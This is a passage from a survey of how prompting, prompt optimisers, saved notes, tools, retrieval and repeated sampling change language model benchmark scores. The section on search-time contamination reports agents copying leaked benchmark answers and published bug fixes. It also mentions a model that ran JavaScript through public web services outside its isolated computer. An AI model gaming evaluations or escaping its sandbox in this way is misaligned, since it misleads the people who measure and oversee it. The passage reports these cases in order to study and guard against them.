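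These are older models, but examples can also hurt a model trained to reason. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning in absurd versions of everyday situations. DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on this test without examples and between 88% and 98% with them.

Examples help more when they contain information that the model lacks. For instance, a model can't work out how a particular group of researchers separates two categories just by thinking for longer. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025) tested models on classifying what happens in educational conversations. It measured accuracy with kappa, a score of agreement that corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. Adding definitions and examples of the categories raised kappa from 0.48 to 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.38 to 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but barely changed it for GPT-5 and o3.

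### Models that already reason

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested whether prompts still help models trained to reason before they answer. They ran 480,927 evaluations to compare eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Each evaluation used a single answer at temperature 0, the least random setting.

On the eight models that ran without built-in reasoning, five prompts that asked for reasoning scored 3.9 to 4.7 points higher than a prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer. The differences among the five were not significant, so asking the model to devise a plan or invent similar problems worked about as well as asking it to think step by step. On four other models, which reasoned before answering, none of the five prompts changed the average score by more than 0.51 points. Having the model first write its own background document lowered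 the score by 2.95 points.

The two groups contained different models, so built-in reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Preet and colleagues also ran some models with reasoning on and off, without changing the weights. Turning it on raised GPT-5.4's score from 61.2% to 73.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 68.1% to 70.2%. Increasing the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 0.5 to 2.1 points, partly because the models used at most a fifth of the larger limit.

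As with Qwen, the scores depended heavily on how the researchers picked the answer out of each reply. One technique had the model write practice questions before answering the real one, and its score changed by more than 30 points if the scoring program took the first answer in the reply instead of the last.

Prompting techniques can become less useful for newer models even when those models have had no reasoning training. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested six models on writing 218 Python functions, three times with each of five prompts. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo and sometimes made GPT-4o's results worse, but Qwen2.5 still gained substantially from examples.

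*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite for models trained to reason. On a set of competition maths problems, one worked example raised the score of a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 by 467%, to 5.67 times the original. The model must therefore have scored below 18% without the example. The prompt without the example may have kept the model from reasoning normally, in which case most of the gain came from fixing a bad set-up.

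### The effect of wording

The Wharton School's Prompting Science Reports test popular advice about how to phrase a request. For the first report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times with each prompt. Changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" moved GPT-4o's success rate on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but these changes roughly cancelled out over the whole set.

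With 100 trials of each wording, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 20 points, so the largest differences are real. But they are hard to use because nobody knows in advance which wording suits which question. Removing an instruction about the answer's format had a more consistent effect, which was to lower scores.

The series' fourth report found little support for another common piece of advice, telling the model that it is an expert. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* quotes Meincke, who co-wrote the report, as saying that personas matter less today than people once assumed. Preet and colleagues also found little benefit. Their models without built-in reasoning averaged 52.5% when asked to reason "as a reliability engineer", compared with 52.7% when asked for plain step-by-step reasoning.

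### Automatic prompt improvement

A program can also search for a better prompt. In DSPy, a framework for building software from calls to language models, the developer supplies example tasks and a way to score the results, and an optimiser looks for prompt text that scores well. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes two such optimisers. MIPROv2 tries combinations of instructions and worked examples, and uses a statistical model of their scores to decide what to try next. GEPA has a language model read records of failed attempts and rewrite the instructions.

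Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, write the aim as a search for the prompts Π that give a system Φ the highest average score μ on tasks x, with the weights Θ fixed and a budget of B runs:

Π* = argmax_Π E[μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ))], using at most B runs

GEPA proceeds as follows:

1. Score the starting prompt on a set of selection tasks.
2. Take a prompt from the pool of candidates and run it on a small batch of training tasks, recording the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any error messages.
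3. Show the prompt, the record and the scores to a language model, which looks for the causes of failure and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the score does not improve.
5. Otherwise, score the new prompt on all the selection tasks and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection tasks.

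In step 2, GEPA chooses among the prompts that have the top score on at least one selection task, rather than always taking the prompt with the best average. A prompt that solves an unusual problem can therefore still contribute to later versions.

In one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, the system answers questions that need facts from two documents. The starting prompt for its second search was only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first document. GEPA expanded this into about a page of advice, including a warning against rephrasing the original question. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region under the new prompt.

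Agrawal and colleagues report an average gain of 13% for GEPA and 5.6% for MIPROv2 across their benchmarks. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA also beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights, by an average of 6% over six tasks. GRPO used 24,000 runs, and GEPA used up to 35 times fewer.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA independently on two newer models. They also tested a prompt they wrote by hand and SkillOpt, which builds up a file of advice that the scaffold adds to the prompt. The table shows how much each one changed the score on held-out tasks, in points, compared with a one-line prompt.

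| Benchmark | Model | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (250 competition problems) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | +5.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3.8-27B | +7.6 | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| HotpotQA (500 questions) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.6 | −6.2 | −2.1 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | −3.2 | −2.4 |

GEPA clearly helped both models on MATH-500, but on HotpotQA it found nothing better than the one-line prompt. Agrawal and colleagues reported gains on HotpotQA, but their system had to search for documents. Giummarra and colleagues put ten paragraphs containing the answer directly into the prompt, which may have left much less for better instructions to improve.

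Part of the MATH-500 gain came from formatting answers the way the scorer required. DeepSeek's new prompt required exact values instead of decimals and specified how to write multiple-choice answers. The share of its replies with a readable final answer rose from 90.4% to 94.0%, which could account for more than half of its 5.6-point gain. Qwen's gain looks more like better problem-solving. It solved 22 problems only with the new prompt and 3 only with the old one, and its accuracy on intermediate algebra rose from 63.5% to 92.3%. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, rewrote the prompts for both models, so the new prompts may have given the smaller models some of its knowledge.

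The searches took 445 evaluations for DeepSeek and 430 for Qwen on MATH-500, and 1,220 for each model on HotpotQA. Longer prompts also increase the number of tokens used for every later answer. Qwen's replies became shorter and faster, but its input grew from about 163 to 1,414 tokens, so each answer used 63% more tokens in total.

### When a better score is only luck

An optimiser that tries many prompts will sometimes keep one that was merely lucky on the selection tasks. Suppose it tries k prompts that are really no better than the original and keeps the one with the best score on n tasks. Giummarra and colleagues estimate that the winner will appear better by about:

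(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here σ is how much the difference between the new and old prompts varies from task to task. For GEPA on MATH-500 with DeepSeek, σ was 0.231, n was 100 and k was 3, so the formula gives 3.4 points. The chosen prompt gained 6.0 points on the selection tasks, and its advantage carried over to the held-out tasks. On HotpotQA, with nine candidates, the formula gives 3.8 points. The chosen prompt gained only 1.3 points, and this advantage disappeared on new questions. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats the candidates as independent, although each is a rewrite of an earlier one.

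*p1* (2026) compares how much scores vary between prompts with how much they vary between repeated responses to the same prompt. Prompt optimisation works better when the variation between prompts is relatively large, which tends to happen when the tasks are similar. Adding more varied tasks does not necessarily help, because a prompt that suits some of them may not suit the rest.

Optimisers also tend to add little when the starting prompt is already good. Giummarra and colleagues ran a pilot with a carefully written prompt, and neither GEPA nor SkillOpt improved it. *ESPO* (2026), which presents a rival optimiser, reports that GEPA kept adding minor rules to good prompts, making them longer but hardly more accurate. In *MAGE* (2026), which also presents a rival, a fixed step-by-step maths prompt scored 70.0% and beat every optimiser of GEPA's type. MIPROv2 started from 71.1% and ended at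 68.9%, although its results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance.

The search can also level off quickly. In *P^2O* (2026), which alternates GEPA with training that changes the weights, the best score in one GEPA search stopped rising after about eight rounds.

### Notes kept between tasks

An optimised prompt usually stays the same once the search for it ends, but a scaffold can keep writing notes as the system works and add them to later prompts. It is hard to tell whether notes from one task help with a different one.

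In Reflexion, an early example, an agent that fails at a task writes a criticism of its attempt and reads it before trying again. If the agent writes that the key was in the second drawer, its next attempt at that task will be quicker, but the note is useless in another room. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) similarly argues that Reflexion and GEPA build context for single interactions and so do not accumulate long-term knowledge.

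Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves programs instead of advice. The agent can reuse a program for making a tool in any later task that needs that tool, so saved programs should transfer to new tasks better than criticism of one attempt. But they help only when a new task contains a step that one of them can do.

The system in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) attempts tasks, draws lessons from the results and edits them into its existing notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also revises the procedure that writes the notes. Its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The paper reports that when a weaker model used notes written for a stronger one, performance fell 4–7% less than with earlier methods. The usefulness of notes therefore depends partly on the model that reads them, and a developer who switches models may have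 to rewrite them.

Giummarra and colleagues directly tested whether SkillOpt's notes help on new tasks by building its file of advice from one set of questions and testing it on others from the same benchmark. On MATH-500, DeepSeek's file gained 6.0 points on the 50 tasks used to select edits but only 0.4 on new problems. SkillOpt had scored twenty edits on those 50 tasks, for which the formula above predicts an apparent gain of 8.3 points from luck alone. Qwen gained 3.6 points on new problems, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

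The notes hurt performance on HotpotQA. An instruction in DeepSeek's file to include qualifying phrases made its answers longer than the expected ones, which lowered the score. Qwen's file raised its score on the selection tasks from 62.0% to 77.6% but lowered it by 3.2 points on new questions of the same type. Carrying notes over to a different type of task is likely to be even harder.

Notes can look much more useful when agents repeat the same task. *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), from the software company Cognizant, describes a group of agents that ran a simulated amusement park. After each 100-day game, the scaffold revised the agents' strategy notes. The reward rose almost 40-fold, from 12,121 in the first game to 483,019 in the seventh.

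A single series of seven games cannot show how much of that rise came from the notes. Results vary between games even with the same notes, and money earned early buys attractions that earn more later, so small differences in early decisions can lead to large differences in the final reward. To measure the notes' contribution, Cognizant would have to run several series with them and several without. To find out whether the agents had learned anything about running a business that applies beyond this game, it would have to freeze the notes and use them in a game with different rules.

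## How much do tools and retrieval add?

A tool can add new text to the model's input while the model works, such as the output of a program or a page from the web, whereas a prompt or a saved note contains only what a person or an earlier run has already written. The new text can include information that the user didn't have and the model's weights don't contain.

### From request to next decision

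Suppose a user asks for 48,317 × 7,926, and the scaffold has a tool that runs Python code. A tool call then goes as follows:

1. The prompt describes the tool and the format for calling it. The model writes a request in that format, which names the tool and contains the code `print(48317 * 7926)`.
2. The scaffold recognises the request and runs the code.
3. The scaffold adds the output, 382960542, to the conversation.
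4. The model receives the whole conversation, including the output, and either makes another call or answers the user.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write the record of such a run as

H_T = {q, (τ₀, a₀, o₀), …, (τ_T, a_T)}

where q is the question, τ is the model's reasoning at each step, a is its action and o is the text that comes back. The last action is the answer. At each step, the model draws its reasoning and action from a probability distribution π(· | H_{t−1}), which depends on the record so far, so a tool affects the next decision only through the text it returns.

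Without the tool, the model has to produce all nine digits itself. If it has a 98% chance of getting each digit right, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole number right about 83% of the time (0.98⁹). Writing out the long multiplication can help, but each intermediate digit is another chance to make a mistake. Python computes the answer exactly, so the model only needs to write one correct line of code, which is much easier for it than doing the multiplication.

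Retrieval follows the same steps. Wang and colleagues divide web search into two operations. In a search, the model writes a query and gets back a ranked list of web addresses with short extracts. In a visit, it chooses an address and gets back the page's text or a summary. The model can therefore use the extracts to improve its query before opening a page. For a fixed collection of documents, a scaffold can instead use an embedding model to convert each document and the query into lists of numbers, then return the documents whose numbers are most similar to the query's.

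Search can supply facts that a model's weights don't contain. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests models on 335 questions that depend on little-known events, such as minor sports results and earthquakes, from the 90 days before the set was built. Without tools, every model tested answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, the models scored about 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp, an older set of difficult web-search questions. A model that scored 70% on BrowseComp would therefore get roughly 30% to 45% of the new questions right, nearly all of them because of search.

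### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that are difficult even for specialists, and several developers publish scores on it both with and without tools. The first three pairs of scores in the table come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes its tests of the model. Anthropic's earlier results for Claude Mythos Preview come from a summary page titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*, and DeepSeek's own figures for its model come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. The Grok 4 scores come from Wang and colleagues.

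| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain (points) | Tools allowed | Inference budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | Web search, opening pages, running code | 1 million tokens |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | Not given with the scores | Not given with the scores |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | Not given with the scores | Not given with the scores |
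| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | Web search, opening pages, running code | Up to 3 million tokens with tools |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | Not stated | Maximum reasoning effort |
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | Web access | Not stated |

Only the gains within each row measure the effect of tools. Wang and colleagues also mention 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, but it is a different system, so its lead over Grok 4 without tools does not come from tools alone.

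Even within a row, it's hard to tell what produced the gain. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 search and code together, so its 4.1-point gain could come from finding missing facts, calculating better or both. The model may also have used more tokens when it had pages to read, although the limit was 1 million with and without tools.

Tools can help far more when a task requires precise work with images. Chartography has 100 tasks on reading unusual charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. In BenchCAD, the model receives several views of a machine part and must write code that reproduces its shape. The score is the volume the two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. GDP.pdf tests work with long professional documents, and its score is the share of grading criteria the answer meets.

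With tools, the model could crop images and run code on an isolated computer that held the files. Anthropic ran every test at maximum effort and averaged five runs. Each cell shows the score without tools, then the score with them. The Opus 4.8 scores come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | 17.0%, 75.0% | 29.6%, 83.0% | 42.6%, 86.2% |
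| BenchCAD | 0.277, 0.521 | 0.366, 0.821 | 0.437, 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | 77.5%, 84.8% | 83.4%, 85.5% | 85.4%, 85.1% |

On Chartography, tools doubled Fable 5.1's score and more than quadrupled Opus 4.8's. With tools, a model can run a program to measure where a line falls on a chart instead of estimating it by eye. On BenchCAD, tools let the model check what its code produces and correct it. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored much higher on both benchmarks with tools than with thinking alone, at the same or lower cost. Running a short program can cost less than generating thousands of tokens of reasoning about an image.

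The gain from search also depends on how much the model already knows. *LiveBrowseComp* tested models on BrowseComp with and without search, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Search raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points, from 44.5% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%. A leaderboard that listed only the scores with search would show the two models about 3 points apart, but not how much search helped each one.

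Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi Deep Research, a model its developers had fine-tuned for web research, with and without web search. Search raised its score from 72.5% to 87.3% on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and from 28.5% to 40.6% on the harder MedXpertQA. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, its score rose only from 89.0% to 91.3%. The weights were the same in both conditions, although the earlier fine-tuning probably helped the model use search well.

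### When tools add little

Tools add little on some tasks. Fable 5.1's scores on GDP.pdf with and without tools differ by only 0.3 points, a gap that chance could easily produce on 100 documents. Opus 4.8 gained more, but part of its gain may have come from having access to more of the documents' text. In the runs without tools, Anthropic cut off files that were too large to send, while in the runs with tools, the model had each file on its computer.

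Tools also added little on ArXivMath, a set of 49 problems from recent mathematical research. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them over four attempts per problem, a gain of five correct answers out of 196. Running code gives exact arithmetic, but the model had few failures left to fix because it already succeeded on about nine in ten attempts without tools.

In Davidson and colleagues' survey, an early example was Toolformer, a fine-tuned model whose translator brought no clear gain in translation.

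Models can also use a search tool badly. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query came from and found that more than half the queries started from the model's own guesses, a share that rose above 60% later in a run. After a failed search, models often just reworded the same query. Searching from a guess is a quick way to confirm it if it is right, but a model that starts with the wrong person or place can search for a long time without getting closer.

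A model can find the right page and still not use it. *LiveBrowseComp* counted evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, four models used between 24.7% and 32.2% of the useful evidence they retrieved.

Misleading text can make search worse than no search. Another *LiveBrowseComp* experiment used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. The researchers removed every document that supported a correct answer, leaving irrelevant documents and some that looked relevant but didn't help. Across six models, the average score fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with search over the remaining documents, again counting the best of four attempts. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

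The models had the same weights in both conditions, so they could in principle have ignored the documents and given the same answers as before. The researchers conclude that the searches drew the models away from correct answers. Some models may also have been reluctant to give an answer that no document confirmed, and a user might prefer that caution to a confident guess. The experiment shows how badly search can fail, but ordinary web search rarely leaves out every useful page, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in practice.

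Retrieved text can also fill the context window. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested coding agents on the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, trims long tool outputs but never shortens the whole conversation. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 attempts overflowed the 131,000-token window and failed. Two scaffolds that do shorten the conversation had only one such failure between them, but they solved about as many problems, so many of the overflowing attempts might have failed even with more room.

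### When search finds the answers

Benchmark questions often come from public websites, and researchers usually publish the finished benchmark online too. An agent with web access can therefore find the answer to a test question instead of working it out. Wang and colleagues call this search-time contamination. They looked for it in Tongyi's runs at three levels:

- links to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions
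- pages that contain the question but not its answer
- pages that contain both

In one run, Tongyi was working through a medical question when it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained the answer. It abandoned its own reasoning and gave the answer from the page. The agent may at first copy the wrong letter, because websites sometimes list the options in a different order.

On MedMCQA, Tongyi found both question and answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, and it got about 95% of those right. If it would otherwise have answered them at its no-search rate of 72.5%, the leaked answers added

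(507 / 2,089) × (94.9 − 72.5) ≈ 5.4 points

or about a third of the 14.9 points that search appeared to add. This is a rough estimate because the 507 questions may not be typical. Just before Tongyi found a leaked answer, its provisional answer was right only 19% of the time, counting no answer as wrong. If these questions were unusually hard, leaks account for more of the gain.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to come from comparing Tongyi's 24.8% on all 149 questions with its 20.8% on the 77 where they detected no links to benchmark sites, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. They detected a page with the full answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points to a score. Finding the question without its answer did not consistently help.

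Search can often leak benchmark answers without inflating the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages that contained both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so leaks could explain at most 2 points. Leaks matter most on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong.

The answer to a coding test problem is often a published bug fix. SWE-bench problems come from real projects whose developers have already fixed the bugs, so an agent with web access can look up the fix on GitHub. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), and went on to edit a file in 310 of those. Claude models retrieved it in only 4 of 445 attempts, so the same web access would have inflated some models' scores much more than others'.

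Of the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that retrieved the fix, 96% passed. Attempts that never used the network passed 71% of the time, coincidentally the same percentage as the share that retrieved the fix. The 25-point gap doesn't reliably measure how much retrieval inflated the pass rate, because agents may have been more likely to look for help on harder problems. Liu and Han discarded all scores from runs with web access and blocked the network, having previously relied on the prompt to prevent its use. Finding an existing fix is useful in ordinary work, but it is weak evidence that an agent can repair a bug nobody has fixed.

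Blocking the whole web would also remove the legitimate benefits of search, so some testers try to block only the answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions and had Claude Opus 5 check every record for leaked answers. Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong, even if the model could have solved the question without the leak. It also stopped Fable 5.1 from opening addresses that had not already appeared in the conversation. In earlier tests, a model that could open any address was able to run its own JavaScript through public web services, outside its isolated computer, so a list of permitted tools would have understated what it could do.

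Searching only selected sources doesn't reliably prevent leaks either. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, opened no pages with leaked answers on the same 100 MedQA questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. New questions prevent leaks for a while, but the *LiveBrowseComp* questions are now on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets, where later search agents may find them.

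## How much do more attempts and more copies add?

A user who gets a wrong answer from a model can run it again, and the new attempt may take a different route and succeed. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. By this formula, a model that fails nine times out of ten would produce a correct answer to most tasks given ten attempts at each.

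### Why real attempts fall short of the formula

Every attempt uses the same weights and the same prompt, so a model that misreads a question once will probably misread it again. This makes p high on some tasks and close to zero on others. Suppose p is 0.2 on half the tasks in a benchmark and 0 on the rest. The average is still 0.1, but ten attempts solve only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45% of the tasks. If p is 1 on a tenth of the tasks and 0 on the others, extra attempts add nothing.

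Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran models up to 10,000 times on each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. If C of N recorded attempts at a problem were correct, they estimated its pass@k as:

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the record include none of the correct ones.

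Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each. With five attempts, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) rose to 29.6%, and with 250 it reached 56%. If every problem had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, coverage would have been 58% after five attempts and practically 100% after 250. They found that coverage often follows a flatter curve, c ≈ exp(a × k^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are both negative. A curve of this form fitted to the DeepSeek results for one and 250 attempts predicts 27% coverage after five, close to the measured 29.6%.

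Even so, the gains were large, especially for weak models. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% coverage on a set of competition maths problems to 57% with 10,000 attempts. But more attempts didn't help the Pythia models on CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems. Their chance of success on each attempt was effectively zero, and none of them solved a single problem.

Several attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than one with an expensive model. Running DeepSeek five times on every SWE-bench Lite problem cost $10.80, while running GPT-4o once on each cost $39 and solved 24.0%. These 2024 prices are out of date, and the comparison assumes there is a way to pick out DeepSeek's successful repairs.

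### Picking the right attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user usually needs one answer. Brown and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's coverage on the competition maths problems rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They also tested three ways of picking one answer from the attempts, and over the same range the one that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% correct.

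The simplest way to choose an answer from several attempts is a majority vote, which helps when the most common answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. In the table, a model always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer.

| Attempts | Vote correct if p = 0.6 | Vote correct if p = 0.4 | At least one attempt correct if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 92% |
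| 25 | 85% | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | Over 99.9% |

With p = 0.4, more attempts make the vote less likely to be right, even though at least one attempt is almost certain to be correct. With many attempts, the benchmark score from voting therefore approaches the share of problems where the right answer is the most common one. That explains why Brown and colleagues' votes stopped improving at around 100 attempts. The right answer can still win without a majority. For example, it wins with 35% of the attempts if no single wrong answer appears as often.

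*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions with 16 responses to each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was correct in 87.7% of cases, so a perfect selector would have gained 9.3 percentage points over the vote. In more than half of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the responses was correct.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how shared errors limit a vote. If γ is the correlation between voters, n of them produce a result about as stable as that of

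n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. With γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Stability is no help on questions where most voters are wrong, since a larger vote only makes the wrong result more certain.

Different models' errors are correlated too, so using several models does not solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A vote among them scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but high coverage is weak evidence of ability on a multiple-choice test, because with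 four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time.

Voting also requires answers that can match. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so code usually needs a verifier, which checks each attempt separately. A verifier can find a correct answer that appeared only once, but it has to be very accurate when correct answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the rest. It then accepts 495 wrong attempts, so only 17% of the attempts it accepts are correct. The trained verifier that Brown and colleagues used levelled off at about the same point as voting.

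Brown and colleagues checked 105 solutions with correct final answers by hand and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the verifier's failure, and a better verifier could have used the valid reasoning to identify correct solutions.

Running tests is more reliable than asking a model for its opinion, and a proof checker is more reliable still. But tests can be wrong. On 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset itself listed as correct. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that could pass the same repair on one run and fail it on another, though excluding these problems made little difference to the results.

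The 56% for DeepSeek also depends on having the benchmark's own tests. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 250 repairs passed those tests, which an agent normally doesn't see. Programmers with new bugs would have to write tests that could identify the correct repair, and would fix less than 56% of the bugs if their tests let wrong repairs through.

### Searching through partial solutions and programs

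Each new attempt starts from the beginning, so one early mistake can waste all the work that follows. Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, searches through partial solutions instead. The model proposes several next steps, rates the results and continues from the most promising. If a branch fails, the search returns to an earlier step and tries a different branch.

Searching step by step can work much better than repeating complete attempts. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. Eight complete attempts use 24 steps and have a 66% chance of including a correct solution. A search that tries eight versions of each step and keeps one also uses 24 steps. If it can always recognise a correct step, it succeeds with probability (1 − 0.5⁸)³, or 99%. If its ratings are no better than chance,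 it succeeds with probability 12.5%, the same as a single attempt.

LATS relies less on the model's evaluation of its own answers because it also runs the code it writes. On short programming problems, it improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

Evolutionary search works on complete programs. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, keeps a pool of programs and repeats three steps:

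1. Show a language model some of the best programs so far and ask for changes.
2. Run each new program and score the result automatically.
3. Add the promising ones to the pool.

GEPA's search for better prompts has much the same structure. Each new program can build on earlier successes, which independent attempts can't do, so the chance of success may rise as the search goes on. But the search needs a score that shows which failures are closer to a solution. A program that packs shapes into a box can be scored by the space it saves, but most attempted proofs are simply wrong, so they are hard to rank this way.

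*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a case where this kind of search helped only partly. The mathematician Gergely Bérczi used AlphaEvolve on conjectures about a family of coefficients. It did not settle the harder cases, but its results suggested a formula, which he gave to another system.

Building on earlier attempts can also keep a search stuck on a bad idea. Johan Land (2026) found in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* that repeated refinement made his system's attempts less varied and lowered its score.

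### Land's system for ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and submit at most two guesses. Several rules often fit the examples, so a solver can't confirm its answer by checking that its rule fits them.

Land's system makes up to 29 independent attempts at each puzzle. Eight use a text version of the grids, ten use a picture and eleven write a program that transforms the grid. GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the attempts, Gemini 3 makes seven and Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. If the early attempts agree, the system stops after eight. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including their reasoning, and each ranks its best two answers.

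In results announced in February 2026, the system scored 72.9% on puzzles that Land had not seen, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. The system gained 20 points over the model it mainly relied on, at about 20 times the cost. Land reports a gain of 18.7 points, but that is over GPT-5.2 Pro, which his system did not use. He also describes a 54.0% entry as Gemini 3 Pro alone, although his table attributes it to a refinement system built by Poetiq.

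Land could see which attempts were right on a public set of puzzles with 167 test grids, and could compare ways of choosing among the attempts. The figures for voting and for judging without combining answers are calculated from the gains he reports.

| Way of choosing | Grids solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (two most common answers) | 120 | 72% |
| Judges choose among the attempts | 127 | 76% |
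| Judges may also combine attempts into a new answer | 128 | 77% |
| Perfect choice among the attempts | 144 | 86% |

Most of the gain over a single model probably came from making varied attempts, since a simple vote already solved 72% of the grids. However, Land did not run GPT-5.2 alone on the same grids, and he tuned the system on this set. The variety came partly from how he presented the puzzles. On the 130 grids that received all 29 attempts, programs solved seven that no text or picture attempt did, and picture attempts solved six that nothing else did. All the programs failed on one puzzle that involved magnifying a small region, but only three of the ten picture attempts did.

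In all seven of the judges' extra grids, only a minority of attempts had the right answer. On one grid, twelve attempts gave the same wrong answer, eight gave a different wrong answer and one was right. The judges found that the attempts agreed on the main rule but not on what happened at the grid's edge, and they used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. But they could also side with a mistaken majority, as they did on a puzzle about flowing water. Its final grid had walls that hadn't appeared in the examples, and the judges dismissed the few attempts that handled them correctly.

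### Longer reasoning by the same model

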